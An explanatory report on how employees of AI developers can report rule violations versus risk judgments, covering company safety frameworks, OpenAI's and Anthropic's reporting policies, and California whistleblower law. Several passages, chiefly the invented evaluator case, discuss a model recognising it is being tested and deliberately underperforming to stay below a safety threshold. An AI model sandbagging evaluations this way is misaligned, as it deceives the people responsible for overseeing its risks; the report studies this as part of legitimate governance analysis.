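# Reporting violations and reporting danger at AI developers

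## The difference between a violation and a danger

Employees of companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often know before outsiders what a new model can do and how well the company has checked it. The larger developers have procedures for these employees to report wrongdoing, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have added protections for those who use them. Most of these arrangements are designed for the ordinary whistleblower, who notices the employer breaking the law and tells the authorities. But an employee may also believe that something the company is legally allowed to do is dangerous. It is much less clear where that employee can report the concern, and in 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn".

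### Frameworks, policies and channels

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds and the safeguards the company will apply once a model reaches them. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such systems, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on the model's answers, controls on who may bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity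 and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and Anthropic still describes its own that way. But *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, explains that a California statute, SB 53, now requires every large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer counts as large if it has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or is training, at least one model with 10^26 or more computing operations. An employee who catches such a company breaking its own framework may therefore have caught it breaking the law. However, Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, and the statute does not necessarily enforce every promise in the RSP.

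A reporting policy sets out what employees may report, to whom, and what happens next. The range of matters they may report is called the policy's material scope. Reports made through an internal channel go to someone inside the company, such as a manager, the compliance department, an anonymous hotline or a board member. Reports made through an external channel go to an outside authority, such as the California Attorney General or the European AI Office, which runs an online reporting tool. Journalists are also outside the company, but the law generally gives less protection to people who go to them.

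Retaliation is adverse treatment of an employee for raising a concern. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious forms, but OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also counts subtler ones, such as a pattern of isolating the person. Where a law forbids retaliation, the employee can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or get their job back.

### Two kinds of report

In a violation report, someone alleges that a law, a regulation or a company policy has been broken. Both the person making the report and whoever receives it can compare the conduct with the rule, for example by checking whether the company ran a test that its framework required, and ran it on time. The facts may be hard to establish and the wording of the rule may be open to argument, but the question is about something that has already happened or failed to happen, and documents can often settle it.

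A risk judgment is an employee's view that conduct is dangerous, whether or not it breaks a rule. The employee estimates how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it the company's decision would add. The employee may think the rule itself is inadequate. In that case, an investigator who finds that the company fully complied with the framework has not answered the objection.

Either can occur with little or none of the other. Anthropic disclosed a violation that involved hardly any danger in October 2024, when it said it had finished a round of model evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its framework allowed. Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the RSP, attributes the delay to work that improved the evaluations and judges that the lapse posed minimal risk. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an article by the legal research institute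 LawAI, gives a hypothetical example of danger without a violation. Safety tests show that a model, with a little manipulation of its prompts, gives extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons, and the company deploys it anyway. If no law forbids the deployment, an employee who warns the government has no violation to report, and California's general whistleblower statute does not apply.

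Permitted conduct is conduct that breaches no law or company policy. Calling it permitted doesn't imply that anyone has examined it and found it safe.

### How permitted conduct can be dangerous

There are at least four ways a company can follow every rule and still do something dangerous. The list is the author's own analysis, and the examples come from company documents, legal commentary and press reports.

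A developer's safety framework may leave out the risk that worries an employee. Even official lists of catastrophic risks differ. According to Kodama and Chen, California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Only the European code includes harmful manipulation, and only SB 53 includes systems that autonomously commit crimes such as murder or extortion. Companies also change their own lists. When OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported objections from several experts, though not from every researcher it consulted. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An employee who shares his worry now has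 less in the framework to point to. LawAI describes another possible gap, a hypothetical model that gives expert guidance on building conventional bombs and using them in terrorist attacks. Such a model could endanger many lives, but conventional bombs are not on the usual list of weapons.

The threshold may be too lax. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research and development to settle an awkward case, in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it down and the overall pace stays level. Anthropic says the model in that case has not crossed the threshold, because the company wants to catch runaway acceleration. It adds that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A researcher could accept every measurement in that case and still think the line is in the wrong place. Security thresholds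 raise the same kind of dispute. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets a defined level of protection for its models. Its earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers it had to withstand, but in May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the biological threat it had in mind required large numbers of people to gain access to an unguarded model, which theft by a few employees was unlikely to bring about. That argument is respectable, but it is an estimate, and a security engineer might make a different one.

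A threshold describes a capability, and the test used to measure that capability may mislead. Anthropic warns in its framework that AI systems "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Evaluators can also make mistakes. The lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024 included evaluations run without basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The resulting scores can be lower than what a determined user would get, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large shortfall was low.

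By February 2026 Anthropic had stopped tying its thresholds to tests fixed in advance, partly because such tests may miss emerging risks. It instead asked its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This is probably safer, but it makes violations harder to identify. That month Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". When compliance depends on a judgment like that, an employee who disagrees will struggle to show that anyone has broken a rule.

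Lastly, the company may amend the rule before it acts. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer pauses while others continue, though it keeps some promises to delay that depend on what competitors do. Going ahead without the recommended safeguards would have breached the old text but may be permitted under the new one. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the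 company must publish them no later than the day they take effect. An employee who thinks an amendment is reckless therefore has no violation to report if the company followed this procedure.

A company can also be revising its safety rules while it assesses a model under them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had neared a critical threshold. Nothing in this episode suggests that OpenAI loosened a rule to release a model, and two weeks later it placed Astra at the Critical level. But an employee could not have known in August which version of the framework would apply.

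### The evaluator's case

The following case is invented and kept simpler than real cases so that the same facts can be checked against each policy and law.

A developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards if a model scores above 50% on a test of dangerous biology. The developer's new model scores 41%. One of its evaluators believes the score understates the model's ability because the model recognises that it is being tested. She estimates a 3% chance that releasing the model will contribute to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The developer intends to release it without the extra safeguards, which would not violate the law or the framework.

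Her suspicion would matter even if the model were deliberately failing fewer than one in five of the questions it could answer. If it fails a share *s* of them, its observed score is (1 − *s*) times its true score, so an observed score of 41% means a true score above the 50% threshold once *s* exceeds 18%. A 3% chance of more than 50 deaths gives an expected toll above 1.5 deaths (0.03 × 50), although some of those deaths might have occurred without the model's help.

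The company could reply that a model can recognise a test and still do its best, so she needs evidence that recognising the test lowered the model's score. Her 3% is a personal estimate, and an honest, careful colleague with the same transcripts might say 0.3%. The company could even accept her figure and still release the model, arguing that its benefits outweigh the risk or that rival models already offer the same help. Real frameworks allow for such arguments. Anthropic commits to explaining in its periodic risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, and it requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a comparison with competitors' models plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

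The evaluator and her employer may disagree about how large the risk is, or about how much risk is acceptable. What happens later is unlikely to settle either disagreement. If the company releases the model and no attack follows, that wouldn't show she was wrong, because she thought there was a 97% chance of no attack.

Small changes to the facts would give her a violation to report. If the framework obliged the company to investigate signs that a model was underperforming on purpose, and nobody had done so, she could cite the clause. If the company had publicly misrepresented the test result, she could cite SB 53, since Kodama and Chen list false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk among the possible breaches. The case rules out both. Real thresholds also usually describe a capability rather than set a percentage, which makes it easier to argue that a company has misapplied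 its own rule. The evaluator can't make that argument here, so she has only a risk judgment to report.

### May she report it, must anyone examine it, and what protects her?

An employee can find that an AI developer's conduct is a violation but not a danger, or the reverse. Discussions of whistleblowing tend to treat the two questions as one.

Whether she may report it depends partly on material scope. OpenAI's 2024 reporting policy listed AI safety only under violations of law or company policy. The January 2026 policy that replaced it accepts safety concerns that involve no alleged violation. Anthropic's RSP provides a channel for reporting potential noncompliance with the RSP. Her duty of confidentiality also matters. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a government official, but, as LawAI points out, only for the purpose of reporting or investigating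 a suspected violation of law. The evaluator suspects no violation, so the immunity does not cover her if her evidence includes trade secrets.

Permission to report does not oblige anyone to examine what she says. A hotline operator can log her message and close the file because she has named no rule. It also doesn't help her much that senior people have reviewed the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at every stage of a model's development, and says the company's internal advisory group and a board committee may in turn review the decisions. Such a review could still miss her particular objection. She needs someone competent to consider the claim that the model recognised the test, look at her evidence, and tell her what they concluded.

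Protection from retaliation is a separate matter, and its strength depends on its source. A company can promise in its reporting policy not to retaliate, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cautions that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. Most American technology workers are employed at will, which means the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. A statute gives an employee firmer protection, but only if it covers her, the subject of her report and the recipient she chooses. For example, it might protect a warning she sends to a regulator but not the same warning sent to a newspaper.

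Reporting internally is not a safe default either. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that companies have often been accused of punishing employees for reporting internally. It does not prove that internal reporting is riskier than going outside, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, internal reporters will make up most of the cases even if their individual risk is no higher.

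## What company reporting policies accept

According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), two of the six major AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published a reporting policy. OpenAI now accepts reports based on judgments of risk but promises little about how it will handle them. Anthropic promises to investigate and to inform its board, but only when an employee alleges a breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

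### OpenAI's first policy

OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its confidentiality agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that insiders had complained that July that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

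OpenAI's policy listed AI safety among the subjects employees could report, but only as "violations of laws, regulation, or company policies". The list was not exhaustive, and OpenAI told staff to speak up when in doubt, so employees could also report a judgment about risk. OpenAI had specialist staff to investigate alleged misconduct, and it took some categories of misconduct to its board's Audit Committee. But it treated objections to its research roadmap, product launches or general direction as concerns about business or policy decisions, and referred them to the teams responsible for the subject. An evaluator's objection to a release would therefore have gone to the people in charge of that release.

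OpenAI said it would review every concern, but it set no deadline and offered feedback only case by case. It also asked employees not to investigate concerns themselves. That is sensible for embezzlement, where an amateur could tip off the suspect, but it suits a safety evaluator badly, because investigating is her job and more tests may be the only way to find out whether she is right. OpenAI left the request out of its 2026 policy.

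The promise against retaliation was wider than the promise to investigate. It covered anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern proved unsubstantiated. An employee who reported a judgment about risk could therefore claim protection from retaliation but had no right to an investigation.

OpenAI described the same policy as covering more in a survey of AI developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that assesses developers' safety practices, asked which concerns each policy explicitly covered. OpenAI ticked the option for credible safety concerns "that may not violate specific policies" and linked to the October 2024 text, which contains no such category. OpenAI may have been counting the referral to responsible teams as coverage, or describing an internal practice that the document did not yet include.

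AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of lawyers and whistleblowing scholars, and published its conclusions in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It credited OpenAI with protecting contractors and providing an anonymous channel that allowed two-way communication. It objected mainly to the role of the legal team, which received reports and also had a duty to defend the company. AIWI also thought it unclear which reports would trigger an independent investigation. It warned readers not to conclude that OpenAI was worse than its competitors, since none of them had published a policy at the time.

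### Two procedures since January 2026

The policy that replaced it, dated 12 January 2026, has a separate category called "AI Safety Concerns". OpenAI defines these as good-faith concerns that its technology "could pose a risk of harm" to customers, other people or society at large. The definition sets no minimum for how likely or serious the harm must be. OpenAI's examples include emerging risk from new model capabilities, insufficient mitigations for known risks, and gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). An employee can raise any of these without claiming that someone broke a rule.

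OpenAI handles them differently from misconduct, its term for a breach of law, regulation or company policy.

| Step | Misconduct | AI Safety Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where to start | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion with colleagues where possible; Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for 2 business days | No stated deadline |
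| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance and subject-matter experts; no stated check for conflicts |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone violated a law or policy | Whether the right people decided, or are deciding, on sufficient information |
| Possible outcome | Investigators report their findings and settle the outcome and any discipline with a manager | Compliance accepts that suitable people made the decision, or escalates the matter |
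| Reply | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended; no stated deadline |

Compliance can escalate a safety concern to senior leadership, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation, that people can disagree about AI safety in good faith, and that the result may not satisfy the employee.

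There are decent reasons for this design. A colleague who honestly believes that a release is safe has done nothing wrong, and it would be unfair to interview them like a suspect. Compliance officers are also poorly placed to overrule specialists on pathogen biology. OpenAI says that resolving these concerns "can be a high context endeavor", so they are usually best discussed by the people doing the work.

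But if the right people had all the information and still made a dangerous decision, Compliance has grounds to close the review without answering the employee's question. The employee also has no deadline to cite if the model is due for release next week. AIWI welcomed the new timelines as an improvement to the policy as a whole, but OpenAI states the 2-day and 30-day targets only in its account of misconduct.

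OpenAI also discourages staff from reporting some disagreements. It asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Careful, well-meaning people can still underestimate a danger, so an employee who read only that sentence might drop a well-founded concern about risk. But in the next paragraph, OpenAI encourages staff to raise decisions that worry them on safety grounds.

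### Which procedure applies

The boundary between the procedures is least clear for reports about the Preparedness Framework, where it matters most. OpenAI gives noncompliance with the framework as an example of an AI Safety Concern, but it classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with any violation of law.

Suppose a team skips a test that the framework requires. A report about this looks like a safety concern if the team forgot, but skipping the test to meet a launch date is misconduct. The employee who noticed will rarely know why the team skipped it, and finding out is normally the purpose of an investigation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so even an honest oversight might break the law, which would make it misconduct. OpenAI doesn't explain which procedure takes priority. Employees don't have to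 choose, because OpenAI routes reports itself, but its choice determines whether anyone opens an investigation.

OpenAI counts danger without a violation as misconduct only in the workplace, where its definition includes conduct that presents a health and safety risk. An employee who thinks equipment could injure a colleague can therefore ask for an investigation without citing a rule, but one who thinks a model could injure the public gets a review instead. This may be an accident of drafting, since OpenAI's investigators still finish by trying to determine whether someone violated a law or policy.

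### Protection and outside reporting at OpenAI

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against an employee who reasonably believes that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed", even if she is wrong about the danger. If a manager retaliates, that is itself misconduct, so an employee who raised only a judgment about risk can then demand an investigation into how the company treated her.

OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes honest feedback and performance management. Any employer would want that exception, but it leaves room for dispute. If an employee keeps objecting after a review has ended because she considers the matter unresolved, her manager may see her as unable to accept a decision. OpenAI does not explain how it would tell a persistent safety objection from poor performance.

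In 2024, OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. Its 2026 policy no longer expressly prohibits this. Instead, OpenAI assures reporters that it cannot access the metadata that would identify a user of the Integrity Line, and that it will respect requests for anonymity. This technical barrier is valuable, but it won't stop colleagues from guessing who wrote a report. If only four people have read a set of evaluation transcripts, a report that discusses them has four possible authors.

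Employees may also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI lists regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and mentions the California Attorney General for "reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues". It does not list journalists or independent researchers, and it gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid unless the law protects the disclosure. Its website still carried the January version of the policy in July 2026.

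What a policy accepts depends partly on location. In an appendix for Ireland, OpenAI adds "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment" to what employees can report as wrongdoing. For the European Union as a whole, the appendix refers only to potential breaches of EU law, including cases where that law's meaning is uncertain.

AIWI judged in January 2026 that OpenAI had at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It approved of the separate safety category and of the larger role for Compliance, which reduced its worry about the legal team. It also noted that OpenAI doesn't restrict which employees may use the anonymous channel, although SB 53 protects a narrower group. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun revising the policy before it received the assessment, so AIWI's criticism may not have caused the changes.

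Of the gaps AIWI still found, the lack of an appeal is the most serious for risk judgments. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to take the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee herself, and Compliance decides whether the committee hears of it. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is of the company's executives, or whether the subject-matter experts come from inside the company. If those experts designed the test in dispute, they may be judging their own work.

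### Anthropic's noncompliance channel

Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. AIWI called it a partial policy because it covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handled other misconduct, including other violations of law, under policies it had not made public.

Under the first version of the policy, employees reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, and could report anonymously through an outside tool. Reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president. In the current RSP, Anthropic commits to letting employees report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients when a report concerns the officer's conduct.

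That choice matters because the officer also approves development and deployment decisions and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Without it, an employee who thinks Anthropic has interpreted its own framework too loosely could end up reporting to the person who chose that interpretation.

Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any breach it substantiates, and documenting its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. It promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation.

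These commitments, especially the promise to investigate, are firmer than those OpenAI makes to someone with a safety concern. But they apply only when an employee alleges potential noncompliance with the RSP, which is a voluntary framework. Anthropic has a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. A breach of that framework would fall outside the published channel, under some other procedure, unless it also breached the RSP.

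Anthropic has other places for safety concerns. On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its safety practices, it describes an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. A risk judgment would fit in the forum. Anthropic says confidentiality protections allow employees to use its channels without fear of retaliation, but it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous. It doesn't explain who must read forum posts or whether anyone has to answer them.

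In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns that involve no violation, as well as pressure to compromise safety standards. Since the RSP policy is so narrow, Anthropic was presumably referring to documents it has kept private. Employees may be able to read them, but outsiders cannot check whether the company investigates such concerns, discusses them or logs them.

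AIWI asked Anthropic to clarify how the published policy relates to the private ones. It also asked about Anthropic's statement that internal reports of RSP noncompliance are legally protected from retaliation, because the legal basis was unclear. AIWI's article includes no answer to either question. AIWI praises Anthropic for being the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its own whistleblowing system, and for publishing without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, so the claim that there was no regulatory pressure is debatable.

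In a separate clause of the RSP, Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. The clause uses the wider phrase "safety concerns" and does not mention noncompliance, so it covers a former employee who believes something is dangerous but does not allege a violation. It does not release anyone from confidentiality or guarantee that a current employee who speaks publicly will keep her job.

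### Disputing a Risk Report

The RSP also gives employees a way to criticise Anthropic's assessment of risk before the company acts on it. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and its reasons for continuing. Internal experts write a draft, and Anthropic commits to seeking "comprehensive internal feedback" on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then share their decision, the report and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

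An employee who takes part can say that Anthropic has underestimated a risk without accusing anyone of breaking a rule, and her objection can reach the board. As written, this is better than OpenAI's arrangement, where Compliance may end the matter earlier. But Anthropic doesn't promise to answer individual objections and provides no appeal. The board sees the feedback only after the executives have decided, unless the decision relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, which requires board approval. Anthropic also promises not to retaliate against employees for reporting noncompliance, but makes no equivalent promise for critical feedback.

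An employee who objects to a particular release may also have to wait to use the feedback procedure. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but it sets out the feedback procedure only for Risk Reports. The model could therefore be on the market for months before the employee can object through that procedure.

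People also need to see the evidence behind an assessment to criticise it. Until July 2026, Anthropic committed to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now commits to sharing them with at least 200 employees, while other regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. This security argument is reasonable, but a sceptical colleague may need the withheld details to challenge the assessment.

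Outside reviewers could also take up an employee's disagreement. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. Anthropic asks reviewers to state where they disagree with its main claims, and in a full public review they publish their findings. Employees cannot start such a review, though they could try to persuade the Trust to request one. Anthropic also commissions an annual third-party review of its compliance, but that would not help them because it covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

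### What the rewrite left to report

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed what an employee could report as noncompliance. Under the version in force in May 2025, Anthropic committed to act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels if it determined that a model required stronger safeguards but could not put them in place immediately. If Anthropic had made that determination and then done nothing, any employee who knew could have filed a noncompliance report.

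Anthropic now treats many of its safety measures as goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what it intends to achieve in areas such as security and alignment, and Anthropic says these goals are "not hard commitments". According to GovAI, the company says falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Missing a goal is therefore not a breach, but hiding the failure would be, because Anthropic must disclose missed goals in its Risk Reports.

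A similar change affects safeguards that already exist. Anthropic commits either to follow the practices it has described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next Risk Report. So an employee who discovers that the company has weakened a safeguard may have nothing to report yet if someone has recorded the change and intends to disclose it. Anthropic also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. An employee could cite that sentence, but she would have to show that the increase in risk counts as significant.

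The promises to delay development are also difficult for employees to enforce. One applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model capable enough to automate AI research and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match it. Until it loses that lead, Anthropic must delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. An employee who believes these conditions are met needs to know how far along competitors are. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure, so a decision not to delay will rarely be a clear breach.

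The rewrite narrowed the range of safety decisions that can breach the RSP, but it also created new procedural duties, and an employee can check whether Anthropic has met them. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports on schedule, explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and obtain board approval in certain cases. Later revisions also require it to disclose redactions.

The change made less difference to an employee who disputes a measurement. Even the 2025 commitment applied only once Anthropic had determined that a model required stronger safeguards. An employee who thought this determination was wrong would have been reporting a judgment about risk rather than a violation, and the same is true now.

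### Developers without a published policy

Less is known about the other developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compares eight companies as of November 2025. It found no public whistleblowing policy at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though each had disclosed some information.

Google's public code of conduct names channels for concerns, forbids retaliation, and applies to the extended workforce as well as employees. In the institute's survey, Google DeepMind cited this code as its public policy and said that its policies explicitly cover credible safety concerns that may involve no violation. DeepMind also told the institute that some of the relevant policies are internal, so outsiders cannot check the claim against them.

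Meta's code of conduct also describes reporting channels, investigations and a ban on retaliation. It mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find a public copy. Transformer asked Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, whether they were willing to publish AI whistleblowing policies, and neither replied.

xAI has given two accounts that are hard to reconcile. It has said publicly that employees have protections for telling government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which on its face requires danger and not a violation. But when the Future of Life Institute asked what xAI's unpublished policy explicitly covered, the company selected only violations of laws and regulations. It did not select breaches of its own safety framework. Perhaps xAI recognises a danger standard for reports to government and a narrower scope inside the company.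 Even then, the word "imminent" would be an obstacle for someone worried about a model whose misuse might take a year to cause harm.

Microsoft is not among the eight companies the institute compares or the six AIWI rates. Of the Chinese developers in the comparison, Alibaba comes closest to having a public reporting policy. In its code of ethics, it invites reports of violations of law or company rules.

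AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for developers to publish these documents. Its open call, *AI Companies*, has more than 35 signatories and distinguishes three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy or a hotline. At Level 1, it publishes the policy, including who qualifies for protection, how investigations work and whether employees can enforce their rights. At Level 2, it publishes evidence about results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and the number of retaliation complaints.

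AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure does not hurt a developer competitively, because the procedure contains no trade secrets. It points out that companies such as Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML already publish theirs. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 companies in the Netherlands, 54% of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. This is a useful precedent for AI developers, though those statistics presumably cover mostly ordinary misconduct, and developers would need to count reports based on risk judgments separately.

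AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent his organisation a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### The evaluator under both policies

If the evaluator's employer had adopted OpenAI's January 2026 policy, her concern that the model scored below the threshold only because it recognised the test would easily fit the policy's definition. Her employer would expect her to raise it with the people working on the release where she could, but she could go to Compliance or the Integrity Line whenever she wished.

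If she reports only that she estimates the risk at 3% and her colleagues estimate it at 0.3%, Compliance may decide that the right people have considered the matter. She would do better to focus on what those people knew. If they saw the score but not the transcripts in which the model appears to notice that it is being tested, she could argue that they decided on insufficient information. Compliance has committed to examining that kind of problem and can confirm it fairly quickly. It would then have a reason to send the transcripts to the Safety Advisory Group.

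If the decision makers had already read the transcripts and found them unconvincing, she would be in a weaker position. Compliance could end the review without anyone new considering whether the model was hiding its ability. The developer could also release the model during the review, since OpenAI doesn't promise to pause a launch while one is under way.

Under Anthropic's published policy, she has no obvious noncompliance to report, because the company followed its own threshold. She could instead cite Anthropic's broader commitment in the RSP to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk in its Risk Reports, and argue that ignoring signs of test recognition falls short of that. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the authority to interpret that commitment, might well read it differently.

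Anthropic promises to investigate noncompliance reports promptly, and its quarterly updates to the board include unsubstantiated ones. It makes no such promise about posts in the general forum, so an employee has an incentive to present a risk judgment as a violation report. This could easily backfire, because an investigator who finds no violation may close the case without considering her evidence about the model.

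Feedback on a Risk Report would suit her better. She could describe the flaw in the test and recommend a way to check for it, and the board and the Trust would eventually receive her feedback. But if her model came out between Risk Reports, the feedback might reach them after the release she was trying to prevent.

### From the text to the practice

A policy shows what a company has promised its employees, but the company may do more or less than it promised. OpenAI might answer every safety concern within two days even though it has set no deadline. Anthropic might treat risk judgments generously in its private policies. AIWI acknowledges in its open call that even an excellent policy can fail if the company gives investigators too few resources or managers punish people informally.

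Outsiders would need to know how the channels have performed. When AIWI compiled its ratings, it found that no major AI company had published figures on how well its whistleblowing system worked. AIWI later noted that, during a review of the RSP with METR, Anthropic had informally shared some information about the use of its channel. For risk judgments, useful figures would include how many reached a board committee and how many led the company to run another test or change a release.

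Employees may also never use a reporting channel at all. In interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that many did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on how to use it. This is a single anonymous account, and AIWI doesn't name the company. But an employee who believed her manager would find out might skip the training, however the policy was worded.

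## How general whistleblower law treats danger without a violation

A statute that covers danger as well as illegality can protect an employee who warns of a risk more firmly than her employer's promises can. Some whistleblower laws that apply across industries protect people who report a violation of law. Others contain a danger standard, which protects warnings of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

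Until January 2022, New York protected private-sector employees only if their employer had actually broken a law and the violation created a substantial and specific danger to the public. *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), a ruling by the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial-level court, describes the problems this caused. Employers could punish staff for reporting tax evasion or sexual harassment, since neither endangered public health or safety. Courts also dismissed claims from people who reasonably believed their employer had broken the law but could not prove it. The amended law protects employees who reasonably believe there is either a violation or a danger, so it now covers warnings about dangerous conduct that is legal.

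### The patchwork for private employees in the United States

No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers, according to LawAI. Congress has passed laws for particular industries and subjects, some of which cover reports of danger. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, cite a railway statute that protects employees who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. An AI evaluator can't use the railway statute, so her protection depends largely on the state where she works.

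For most frontier developers, that state is California. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a statute or a government rule or regulation. She may report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. She is protected even if reporting is part of her job, as it is for evaluators, who are employed to report bad results.

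Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code can protect an employee who is wrong about the law. In the California Court of Appeal's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a dean had told her superiors that several college policies were illegal, including one that let students who owed fees register for classes. Legal experts disagreed at trial about whether that policy was illegal. The court held that a reasonable belief in a violation is enough even when the violation is debatable, and that the employee's motives are irrelevant. But it did not extend this protection to an employee who merely considers a policy unwise. Section 1102.5 therefore doesn't cover an employee's judgment that permitted conduct is risky.

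Reporting a breach of the company's own rules, such as its safety framework, is not protected either unless a law like SB 53 makes the breach illegal. Section 1102.5 also does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a developer might claim that its test transcripts are trade secrets.

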